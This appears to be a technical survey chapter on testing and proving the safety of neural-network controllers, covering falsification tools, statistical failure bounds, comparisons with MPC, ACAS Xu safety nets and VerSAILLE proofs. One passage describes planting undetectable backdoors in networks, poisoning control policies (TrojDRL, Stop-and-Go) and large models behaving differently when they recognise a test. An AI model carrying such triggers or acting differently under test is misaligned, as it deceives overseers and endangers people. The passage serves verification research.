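Suppose the cart must be within 0.08 of the centre at step 2. The network brings a cart that starts on the right at x to 0.09x by that step, so the cart fails if it starts beyond 0.889. These starts make up 5.6% of the track, so fifty random runs have about a 94% chance of including at least one. A falsifier that starts at 0.5 gets a score of 0.035. It moves right to 0.7, where the score falls to 0.017, and then to 0.9, where the score is −0.001, so it finds a violation on the third run.

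The same falsifier can also get stuck. If it starts at −0.5, the score falls as it moves left, down to 0.04 at the end of the track, where no neighbouring start has a lower score. To reach the failures on the right, it has to pass through the centre, where the score is 0.08. Simulated annealing, a common search method, handles this by accepting a worse candidate with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in the score and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers over time.

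Guided search helps most when a failure requires several unlikely inputs at once. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that random sampling found no violation of the speed limit of 120 in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The car exceeds the limit only if the throttle is high at every early moment, which rarely happens with random values. FReaK, a tool that learns a simpler model of the system and uses it to plan inputs, needed 4.8 simulations on average to find a violation. For the magnet's neural controller, random sampling found a violation of the settling requirement in every attempt, after 38.6 simulations on average, while FReaK needed two. Random runs are a sensible first test, but finding no violations with them is weak evidence if nobody has tried a guided search.

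When several requirements are joined with "and", the combined score is the lowest of their individual scores, which is a problem if those scores have different units. Suppose a car is 10° from its limit on heading and 0.5 metres from its limit on position. The combined score is 0.5, so small changes in heading have no effect on it. If heading is measured in radians instead, the combined score becomes 0.17, and small changes in position have no effect. The combined score also has a kink where the lowest score switches from one requirement to the other, and Ghosh found that this can make a search miss the minimum. In one of Ghosh's test problems, a search that fitted one statistical model to the combined score ended at a point with a positive score, while a search that fitted a separate model to each requirement found the true minimum.

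### Synthify: searching through a stand-in for the network

Falsifying a learned controller also takes a lot of computing time, because every simulated step runs the network. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that an existing tool, PSY-TaLiRo, spent 79% of its time running the network and 14% simulating the car in a small self-driving example. Their own tool, Synthify, does most of the search with a substitute that takes less computation than the network.

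The substitute, or proxy, is a program with one linear formula per output. For the self-driving car, with heading angle η and distance d from the centreline, the steering command is roughly

δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272.

Synthify finds the coefficients by trial and error. It starts from random values and tries 50 small variations. It compares each variation's outputs with the network's while the system runs, then shifts the coefficients towards the variations that match best. It repeats this until the outputs are close enough or the budget runs out.

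Synthify then splits the requirement into its parts. For the self-driving car, the four parts are the upper and lower limits on angle and distance. Before each search, Synthify picks a part at random with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks the part with the lowest score so far. It then uses simulated annealing to search for a violation of that part with the proxy in control. When it finds one, it repeats the run with the real network. If the network also fails, Synthify reports the violation. Otherwise the violation was spurious, and Synthify adjusts the proxy to match the network better on that run.

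Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a quadcopter, lane keeping and platoons of four and eight cars. The networks had two or three hidden layers and 440 to 1,200 neurons. The researchers gave each tool 50 attempts per system and repeated every experiment ten times.

| Measure, averaged over systems | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
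| Attempts that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in ten minutes | 42.2 | 330.2 |
| Time to find one violation (five systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |
| Parts of the requirement violated at least once | 35.3% | 83.9% |

The first average combines very different results. PSY-TaLiRo already succeeded in at least 96% of its attempts on four of the systems and in 42% on the four-car platoon, but it found nothing on the pendulum, lane keeping or the eight-car platoon. The timing comparison leaves out those last three systems.

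Shi and colleagues also removed components of Synthify to see what each contributes. Without the proxy, the success rate fell to 51.7% and the time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. The slowdown can't explain the lower success rate, since the number of attempts was the same. Perhaps the linear proxy gives a smoother score to search. Without splitting the specification, Synthify still succeeded on every attempt, but it violated only 46% of the specification's parts because it kept finding the easy failures.

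The proxy's outputs differed from the network's by 19% of the output range on average. That would be a poor result for an equivalence check, but it does little harm to the reported violations, since Synthify confirms each one on the real network. The error matters more when Synthify finds nothing, because the proxy may behave well exactly where the network fails. The experiments provide little evidence about that case. Shi and colleagues took their eight systems from a set of fifteen and left out the other seven because earlier experiments had never found a violation in them. The results therefore show how fast Synthify finds failures that exist, but not how far to trust a search that finds none. Synthify also needs inputs that are short lists of numbers, since a linear formula over camera pixels would have too many coefficients to fit.

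### Later tools

With the proxy in place, running the real network took only 5% of Synthify's time, while simulating the plant took 66%. Several later tools therefore learn a substitute for the plant as well. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a decision tree to guide the search, and *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns equations of motion and computes the inputs that should break the requirement.

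*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the whole run, including the controller's actions, on the log from the controller's training. Given a new test, such as a parking layout, the model generates several imagined runs and estimates the chance of failure. The search for failures uses only these estimates, and the real simulator then runs the 50 most promising tests. Xu and colleagues count only new failures, because a search that starts from failures in the log can find the same ones again.

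On a parking task, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures per 50 tests, against 11.2 for the best competing combination of predictor and search and 0.5 for random sampling. On a car that drives from camera images, DreamTest found 12.2 against 6.8. On a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, it found 21.5 against 17.6, but that difference was not statistically significant.

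Xu and colleagues also reran logged tests with the final controller. For the camera-driven car, 10% of the results changed, and more tests went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. A team that retrains a controller therefore has to test it again.

A search can also keep finding the same kind of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal to an earlier predictor-based search, so that it looks for tests that are both likely to fail and different from one another. FalsifyAI keeps inputs that exercise the network in new ways and searches near them for lower scores. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the first tool of its kind for neural controllers.

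Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the inputs. They give it the requirement, the signal names, the latest runs and the moment at which each run came closest to a violation. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 competition requirements, and on six it found a violation with its first simulation every time. From names such as "throttle" and "speed", a language model can infer that it should press the pedal, which a numerical search has to discover. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Results were worse on the four requirements that concern neural controllers. The model found a violation of one at the first attempt, of another in one attempt out of ten, and of the other two never. However, it had a budget of 100 simulations, while the other tools had 1,500.

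### What a series of clean runs supports

If a search finds nothing, the team cannot turn that into a failure rate, because the search chose its own tests. Independent random runs do support such a claim. Let p be the probability that a run fails. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

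If a controller completes N simulated runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/N. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty series of N runs would be free of failures. After 1.5 million runs without a failure, the bound is 2 in a million. To support a claim of 1 in a billion, the team needs about 3 billion such runs, which would take a thousand machines almost a year at ten seconds per run. A single failure among the N runs raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

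The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which makes it attractive for controllers that are too large for a verifier. But its result depends heavily on how the team draws the test conditions. For example, the cart that has to be within 0.08 of the centre at step 2 fails 5.6% of the time when its starts are spread evenly over the track. If users always release it between 0.9 and 1, it fails every time, and if testers only start it on the left, they never see a failure. The bound holds in use only if the test conditions have the same distribution as the conditions in use, and nobody knows that distribution exactly for a new product.

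The runs must also be independent. A million runs that share one weather pattern give little evidence about other weather. If the team fixes a failure and retrains, it must restart the count at zero. The bound applies only to the simulated plant, so an error in the simulation's equations can make the bound useless for the real plant, however large N is.

### Failures that sampling cannot exclude

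Suppose the cart's network fails only if the cart starts in one interval a millionth of a unit wide. The track is two units long, so a random start lands there with probability 1 in 2 million. A series of 1.5 million runs would miss the interval about 47% of the time. The statistical bound would still hold, since the failure rate is below it. But a rare failure can matter a great deal if it kills people or if an adversary can cause it. In the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a later analysis of the closed loop found collisions that simulation had missed.

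With more inputs, a failure can be confined to a far smaller region. Take a controller with thirty inputs between 0 and 1, and let s be their sum. A single extra neuron, ReLU(s − 29.5), outputs zero unless nearly all the inputs are close to 1. If the inputs are independent and uniform, the chance that s exceeds 29.5 is 0.5³⁰/30!, or about 4 in 10⁴². No feasible number of random runs is likely to activate this neuron, and its weights look ordinary. The score can't guide a falsifier to the region either, because the neuron has no effect on runs outside it. A verifier would find the region at once, much as the SAT solver found the bug behind thirty control signals.

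A malicious trainer could plant such a neuron as a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output only if the signature is valid. With the secret key, the trainer can alter almost any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature.

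A tester who lacks the key and can only run the clean and backdoored networks cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that secure signature schemes exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

An inspector who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker. The second construction prevents this, but only for simple models in which training leaves the first layer at its random initial values. The trainer draws those values from a doctored distribution, and distinguishing it from the honest one would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and her co-authors give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, under a different hardness assumption.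 They do not prove such a result for deep networks trained in the usual way.

The signature construction also limits what a verifier can do. If the backdoor breaks the required property, a sound verifier will never prove that the controller satisfies it. But to find the counterexample, the verifier would have to forge a signature, so in practice it would time out and return "unknown". A team that treats "unknown" as "probably fine" would accept the backdoored controller.

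It is less clear how far this threatens an ordinary controller. A signature takes up hundreds of bits, which are easy to hide in a camera image but hard to hide in five sensor readings. The attacker would also have to get those exact bits through the sensors, where noise would probably scramble them.

Cruder backdoors already work on control policies. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted them in Atari-playing networks by tampering with as little as 0.025% of the training data (*TrojDRL*, 2020). Wang, Sarkar and colleagues did the same to a controller for autonomous cars, using as the trigger particular traffic conditions that another driver could create (*Stop-and-Go*, 2021). When those conditions occurred, the car accelerated into the vehicle ahead, or braked and sped up in a way that caused a traffic jam. Without the trigger, its training score dropped by at most 1%, so a team that looked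 only at average performance would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Large models that can recognise a test raise a related problem, since they may behave differently in use even without a planted trigger.

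## Proving that the network stays close to an existing controller

A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss. When the network replaces a controller that engineers already trust, a verifier can compare the two, and this is the proof most like equivalence checking for chips. If the actions are continuous, the verifier looks for the largest difference between the two controllers' actions, and someone has to show that the plant tolerates a difference that large. If the controllers pick from a list of actions, the verifier looks for states in which they choose differently.

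### Model predictive control as the reference

At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. The cost usually combines squared distance from the target with squared effort, and the plan must stay within limits such as the ends of the track or the strength of the motor. The controller applies only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again.

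The cart's reference is an MPC controller with a horizon of one step, if the cost is

(1.2x + u)² + 0.2u².

The first term penalises distance from the centre after the push, and the second penalises the push itself. The derivative with respect to u is zero at the minimum, so 2.4x + 2.4u = 0 and u = −x.

Engineers trust MPC because, under standard conditions, it provably brings a linear plant to its target without breaking the limits. But a fast robot or a power converter may need its next action before the optimiser has finished. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear limits, engineers can solve the problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*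 (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) computed the regions for a small chain of masses joined by springs and found 2,235. Adding a second control input raised the number to 9,161. For four other chains, the researchers stopped the computation after an hour.

A ReLU network is also made of linear pieces, and it can represent many of them with few weights. Engineers run the optimiser offline on thousands of states and train the network to reproduce its answers. The network then needs only a small, fixed amount of arithmetic per action. The proofs about MPC do not automatically apply to the network, so someone has to establish how far its actions differ from the optimiser's and whether the difference matters.

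### Computing the largest difference

Fabiani and Goulart find the largest difference with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. They have to express both controllers as constraints of this kind.

For the network, each ReLU gets one variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, give a standard encoding. If the neuron's input z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, then h = ReLU(z) becomes

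h ≥ z, h ≤ z − L(1 − s), 0 ≤ h ≤ Us.

With s = 1, the first two constraints force h = z. With s = 0, the last one forces h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0.

The optimiser is harder to encode, because the program cannot run one minimisation inside another. Instead it includes the conditions that hold at the minimum. Suppose that the cart's motor cannot push left with a force greater than 0.8, so u ≥ −0.8. The conditions are then

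2.4x + 2.4u = μ, u + 0.8 ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, and either u + 0.8 = 0 or μ = 0.

The extra variable μ measures how strongly the limit constrains the solution. At x = 0.5, the solution is u = −0.5 with μ = 0, so the limit has no effect. At x = 1, the solution is u = −0.8 with μ = 0.48. Encoding the "either–or" requires another 0-or-1 variable, and a longer plan needs one for every limit at every step. Since the cost is a convex quadratic and the limits are linear, only the true optimum satisfies the conditions. At least for linear plants, this encoding removes the obstacle that kept Eleftheriadis and colleagues from comparing their networks with the original lane-keeping controller.

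The solver now maximises the difference between the two actions over all permitted states. Without the motor limit, the cart's program has two ReLUs and so four on-off combinations. If the first is on and the second off, the cart is on the right and the difference is 0.1x, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 at x = 1. If the first is off and the second on, the difference is zero. The other two combinations occur only at x = 0, so the largest difference is exactly 0.1. The program needs no guess for ε, unlike an ε-equivalence query, and it also returns the state where the difference is largest. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data if the difference is too large.

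Larger programs have too many combinations to list, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1, which relaxes each ReLU constraint to the region between the ReLU graph and the chord above it. The bounds L and U determine how loose this relaxation is. For a neuron whose input is x, the true range on the track is −1 to 1, and the chord allows h to reach 0.5 at x = 0. With bounds of −10 and 10, it would allow h to reach 5.

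A copy can also command actions beyond the motor's limit. With the limit of 0.8, the network commands −0.9 at x = 1. Engineers can clip the command to the permitted range, and Fabiani and Goulart show that clipping never increases the largest difference, because the MPC action is already inside the range. In the example, clipping lowers the largest difference from 0.1 to 0.08.

### From a bounded difference to a stable loop

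Return to the cart without the motor limit, and write e(x) for the network's action minus the reference's. One step of the closed loop is

x′ = 1.2x − x + e(x) = 0.2x + e(x).

The cart therefore moves as it would under the reference with a small disturbance added to each push. Since e(x) is never larger than 0.1 in size, |x′| ≤ 0.2|x| + 0.1. After k steps from a start x₀,

|x_k| ≤ 0.2^k |x₀| + 0.1(1 + 0.2 + … + 0.2^(k−1)).

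The first term goes to zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.2), so wherever the cart starts, the bound on its distance from the centre approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. If it starts at the end of the track, the successive bounds are 1, 0.3, 0.16, 0.132 and 0.1264.

The size of the difference alone cannot give a better result, because some controllers within 0.1 of the reference do hold the cart at 0.125. But the difference between the cart's network and its reference shrinks near the centre. It is at most 0.1|x|, which gives

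|x′| ≤ 0.2|x| + 0.1|x| = 0.3|x|.

After k steps the distance is at most 0.3^k |x₀|, so x tends to zero. This bound depends on the Lipschitz constant of e, the greatest rate at which the difference can change as the state changes. For the cart this constant is 0.1, and x would still tend to zero for any value below 0.8.

This argument also requires e(0) = 0, which training rarely achieves exactly. If the network output 0.001 at the centre and everything else stayed the same, the cart would settle within 0.001/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.0014, of the centre. Engineers can remove the offset by subtracting the network's output at the target from every action.

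With several state variables, plain distance is a poor measure of progress, since a swinging mass may move away from its target before it returns. Fabiani and Goulart use the MPC controller's own optimal cost, V(x). Under MPC, V shrinks at each step to at most γV, where γ is less than 1. An action error of at most ē adds at most Kē, where the constant K depends on the plant and on V. This gives

V(x′) ≤ γV(x) + Kē,

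which has the same form as the cart's inequality. Let c be the largest cost level for which every state at or below it respects the limits. The plant then stays at or below that level if γc + Kē ≤ c, or ē ≤ (1 − γ)c/K. For the cart, with |x| in place of V, γ = 0.2 and c = K = 1, so the tolerance is the 0.8 found earlier.

Fabiani and Goulart replace the 1 in this formula with a number ρ slightly below 1, so that V keeps falling until the plant is near the target. Close to the target, none of the limits affects the plan and MPC reduces to a single linear formula. They compute the Lipschitz constant of the error with a second mixed-integer program and use it there to show that the plant converges to the target itself.

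These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they combine the largest error with the worst place for it to occur. A network that fails them may still be a good controller. For example, an error of 0.9 exceeds the cart's tolerance. At x = 1 it could push the cart to 1.1, off the track, but at x = 0 it would only move the cart to 0.9.

*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the method to linear plants whose coefficients can vary within known ranges. If the cart's 1.2 could take any value from 1.1 to 1.3 at each step, the reference would multiply x by at most 0.3, and the cart would end within 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143, of the target. For such plants, the paper guarantees only that the state ends in a neighbourhood of the target.

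### Network sizes and run times

In their 2021 experiments, Fabiani and Goulart tested six chains of two to four masses, with four to eight state variables and up to three control inputs, each limited to values from −1 to 1. They trained each network on 20,000 states and solved the programs on a laptop.

| System | Neurons | Largest difference (tolerated) | Time | Lipschitz constant (tolerated) | Time |
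|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 s | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 s |
| b | 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 s | 0.02 (0.21) | 1 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 (1) | 1,179 s | 1.49 (0.14) | 278 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 825 s | 0.04 (0.12) | 43 s |
| e | 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 s | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 s |
| f | 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 s | 0.8 (0.1) | 1,371 s |

All six networks met the condition on the largest difference, and all but c and f met the condition on the Lipschitz constant. The average cost of those two was still only about one part in 100,000 higher than that of MPC. Adding a control input raised the run time much more than adding state variables did.

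The tolerances in the table are generous, partly because the plants are easy. In systems a and b, they exceed the largest permitted action, so a network that always outputs zero would pass the first test. This is physically reasonable, since springs with dampers come to rest by themselves, but it makes the test a weak check on the network. The tolerances also assume ρ = 0.9999, which guarantees a fall in V of only 0.01% per step. Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the constants behind the tolerances numerically, so the differences are exact but comparing them with the tolerances is not a complete proof.

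Sosnin and Tsay tried to speed up the computation by finding tighter values of L and U before starting the solver. Their plant had four state variables and two inputs, and the MPC controller planned nine steps ahead. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60. They ran the solver on a server, with a limit of one hour per network.

The solver found the largest difference for 67 of the deep networks and 19 of the wide ones with simple interval bounds, and for 73 and 25 with the tightest possible bounds. Tightening the bounds helps little because much of the difficulty comes from encoding the MPC controller, which the bounds do not affect. Nine planned steps with upper and lower limits on six quantities require about a hundred 0-or-1 variables, more than the network's 60. The trusted controller can therefore be a bigger obstacle to the proof than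 the network that replaces it. When Sosnin and Tsay left MPC out and asked how far the wide networks could take the plant in a given direction over four steps, the solver finished all 100 problems, in less than 80 seconds on average.

An alternative is to design the existing controller to tolerate the network's error. Robust MPC plans for a disturbance of up to a chosen size at every step. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) treats the difference between the network and the MPC controller as such a disturbance, and proves that if the largest difference is within the size the controller was designed for, the plant converges to a known set around the target. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) fixes the error bound first, designs the MPC controller to withstand errors up to that bound,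 and then selects data and trains the network so that it provably meets the bound.

Nonlinear plants are more difficult because the conditions for an optimal plan are no longer linear, and suboptimal plans can also satisfy them. A mixed-integer linear program therefore cannot represent the controller exactly. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists two problems that earlier work left open: efficiently correcting a network's output so that it respects the limits exactly, and certifying that the resulting loop is stable.

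If the nonlinear reference is an explicit formula, a verifier can check closeness piece by piece. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into boxes and replaces the reference in each box with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. A standard neural-network verifier then checks whether the network stays within ε of every value the reference could take within that bound. If the verifier reports a violation that disappears when the real reference is evaluated, the method splits the box.

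Suppose the cart's reference is u = −sin x and ε is 0.1. On the right half of the track, the program approximates the reference by its tangent at the middle of the box. The standard calculus formula bounds the tangent's error by 0.105. This bound exceeds ε, so the program splits the box, although the true error is never more than 0.077. In each half the bound is at most 0.027, and the verifier can then prove that the network −0.9x is close enough.

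Mathiesen and colleagues applied the method to networks that imitate a plant's equations, but it could also be used for networks that imitate a controller, because it needs only linear bounds on the reference. For networks with three layers of 64 neurons, the proofs took between 0.4 and 95 seconds, and the slowest was for a spacecraft with seven state variables. An older method based on an SMT solver exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten networks of that size. Comparing a large network with a compressed copy took about 89 hours.

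The method can also certify part of the state space when the proof fails for the whole. For a network that predicts 50 future states of a small system, Mathiesen and colleagues found 29 counterexamples but proved closeness on 99.03% of the inputs. An engineer could then use the network in the certified boxes and another controller elsewhere. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have tried this with a controller that picks from a list of actions.

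### The ACAS Xu table and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed the current system on airliners. In the horizontal plane, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A computer uses this model to calculate the expected cost of each advisory in each state and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest entry and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The table is a readable reference in that anyone can look up an entry, although nobody could read all of it.

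Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) give the dimensions of the ACAS Xu tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. Each table covers 41 distances to the other aircraft, 39 directions to it, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the two lose vertical separation, or about 90 million states. There is one table for each of the five previous advisories. With five costs per state, the tables hold more than 2 billion numbers in total. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the tables take up more than 2 GB even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, while a current flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory.

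Researchers therefore trained the 45 networks introduced earlier to imitate the tables. Each previous advisory has nine networks, one for each of nine times to loss of vertical separation. Each network computes five scores from the remaining five inputs. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 take up about 2.3 MB, roughly a thousandth of the tables' size.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the correct entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn. An overall average can hide this gap. If nine states in ten were clear, a network that agreed on 98% of those and 60% of the others would score 94%. The comparison does not show how serious each disagreement is, since "weak left" instead of "strong left" counts the same as "right" instead of "left".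 But some of the networks' errors do matter in flight, since *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports collisions in the closed loop.

The network and the existing controller disagree mostly near decision boundaries, where the best advisory changes and its lead in score over the next one is small. If the lead grows by one unit for every 1,000 feet from a boundary and each of the network's scores is off by up to half a unit, the network may choose differently anywhere within 1,000 feet of the boundary. Regions that call for a turn are narrow, so a larger share of their states is this close to a boundary than in the large clear-of-conflict regions.

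Rounding to the nearest table entry adds another source of disagreement. If neighbouring entries at 1,000 and 2,000 feet hold different advisories, the table switches between them at 1,500 feet. The network switches where its scores cross, perhaps at 1,700 feet. It can therefore match the table at both entries and still disagree with it from 1,500 to 1,700 feet.

### Using the network only where it agrees with the table

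A hybrid controller uses the network in states where it agrees with the table and stores the table's answers for the rest. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed this for ACAS Xu, and Christensen and colleagues describe how the check works. It divides the state space into boxes along the table's grid. For each box, a verifier finds every advisory the network could issue inside it and checks that these are consistent with the table. If the verifier cannot confirm consistency, the box goes into a small table called a safety net. In flight, the program first looks for the current state in the safety net and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

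A verifier timeout does not reduce safety here, because a box with the verdict "unknown" goes into the safety net just as a box with a real disagreement does. The only downside is that the safety net takes more memory. The original work used this tolerance for undecided boxes to save time. It checked every box with a fast method based on linear bounds, then used slower exact solvers only for the boxes still undecided.

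That check covered 304,000 boxes, all with fixed speeds for both aircraft and zero time to loss of vertical separation. The networks in the two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. They took up 122 MB and 218 MB, while the safety nets took up only 162 kB and 39 kB. Checking every combination of speed and time at the resolution of the tables above would require more than a thousand times as many boxes, so these results don't show whether the method is practical for the whole system.

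Christensen and colleagues avoid the verifier by running the network on every grid point and storing each point where it is wrong. They applied this to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons matched at least 97% of the table's entries. The network and the stored points together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. The full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these prototypes.

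The resulting guarantee covers every grid point but, unlike the box-by-box check, not the states in between. The aircraft's software can ensure that the network receives only checked inputs by first rounding each measured state to a grid point, as the original table lookup already does.

A finite table can also be compressed without error. Boniol and colleagues encode each state in 30 bits and store the advisories as binary decision diagrams, a structure long used in chip verification. Each diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits, with identical parts stored only once. Large regions share the same advisory, so much of the table can be merged. For one of the five tables, which covers about 90 million states, the diagram had 902,180 nodes, and reordering the questions reduced this to 483,638.

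The diagrams omit the costs and store only the chosen advisory, which matches the table's in every state. For a fixed order of questions, each function has exactly one diagram, so an equivalence check only has to compare two graphs. This weakens the case for using a network as a compressed copy of ACAS Xu. The diagrams do not help with a controller such as MPC, which has continuous states and actions and no finite table to compress.

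## Proving that the network stays within a set of safe actions

An envelope is the set of actions proved safe in each state, and the network may take any of them. Unlike comparison with an older controller, this method doesn't require that such a controller exist or that the network resemble it. People prove once, from the equations of the plant, that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the plant safe indefinitely. A verifier then proves that a particular network stays within it.

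For the cart, each part took a few lines. The verifier had to consider only one pass through the network, but the conclusion holds for any number of steps. A team that retrains the network has to repeat only the second part. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this split into a general method called VerSAILLE, using adaptive cruise control as its running example.

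### Proving the envelope safe

A car follows another, which drives at a constant speed along a straight lane. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the gap is shrinking. The rear car's controller chooses a new acceleration at least once every T seconds, and full braking raises v by B every second. The cars must never touch, so p must stay above 0.

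Teuber and colleagues write this model in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix computer steps with physical motion. Such a program can assign a value, choose freely between options, discard a run on which a test fails, or let variables follow a differential equation for a while. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. The safety claim is

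start → [(controller; plant)*] p > 0,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the same pattern for a train that must not pass a given point on its track.

The "controller" in this formula is the envelope. It can brake fully, hold the current speed if one condition is met, or choose any other acceleration within the car's limits if a longer condition is met.

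Nobody can check infinitely many repetitions one by one, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that each round of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp > v².

(The published version has ≥ in the second part. The strict form also rules out a gap that shrinks to exactly zero.) If the cars are closing, v²/2B is the distance needed to match speeds under full braking, so the invariant requires a longer gap. Under full braking, p changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate B, so 2Bp − v² changes at the rate 2Bv − 2vB = 0. Full braking therefore preserves the invariant, so the controller always has at least one safe action.

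Suppose the cars are closing at 10 m/s, full braking is 5 m/s² and the control period is 0.1 s. The braking distance is 100/10 = 10 m. If the controller holds its speed, the gap can shrink by another metre before the next decision, and more than 10 m must still be left. The condition for holding speed is

2B(p + Tv) > v², or 10(p − 1) > 100,

so the gap must exceed 1 + 10 = 11 m. The same calculation for other accelerations uses the speed and gap at the end of the period.

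| Action for the next 0.1 s | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 10.59 m |
| Hold speed | 11 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 12.05 m |

The longer condition also covers the case where the cars stop getting closer partway through the period, so the gap is smallest at that moment and not at the end. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks the whole argument.

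### From the envelope to a query about the network

An envelope is a program with many possible actions, while a network computes one. VerSAILLE uses an earlier technique, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a monitor formula, which is an arithmetic condition on the current state and the new action. If the formula is true, the envelope has a run that takes that action in that state. With a for the new acceleration, counted as positive for braking, and A for the hardest acceleration forwards, the monitor for cruise control is

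a = B, or
a = 0 and 2B(p + Tv) > v², or
−A ≤ a ≤ B and the longer condition.

The query for the verifier is "the invariant holds and the monitor fails", with the network's output in place of a. Suppose the network holds speed at a gap of 10.5 m while closing at 10 m/s. This state is a counterexample because the invariant holds (10 × 10.5 = 105 > 100) but the monitor fails (10 × 9.5 = 95 < 100). A gap of 9 m at the same speed cannot be a counterexample, whatever the network does, because the invariant is already false there. Even full braking would be too late to prevent a collision, and a controller that obeys the envelope never reaches that state from a permitted start.

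Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds the query unsatisfiable, the safety claim remains true when the network replaces the envelope. The proof is by induction over the rounds of the loop. The starting state satisfies the invariant. In any state that does, the monitor holds for the network's action, so the envelope also allows that action. The proof about the envelope therefore applies, and the invariant holds again at the next decision. They also construct a dL program that behaves exactly like the network, which makes the conclusion itself a theorem of dL. The result covers most common activation functions, including smooth ones, although their software handles only ReLU networks.

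The guarantee for "unlimited time" may not cover every run. A network is reliable only on the range of values used in training, which for cruise control meant gaps of up to 100 and relative speeds of up to 200. VerSAILLE can add such ranges to the model as a test after every movement of the plant. The model then excludes any run that fails the test, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the gap grows to 120 m and the car then speeds up to close it, the team needs a separate argument for that part of the trip.

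### Why ordinary verifiers fail, and how Mosaic answers the query

Some monitors are simple enough for an ordinary verifier. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a toy example in which the controller sets a car's velocity v directly and the position p must stay positive. The monitor is the linear inequality p + Tv > 0.

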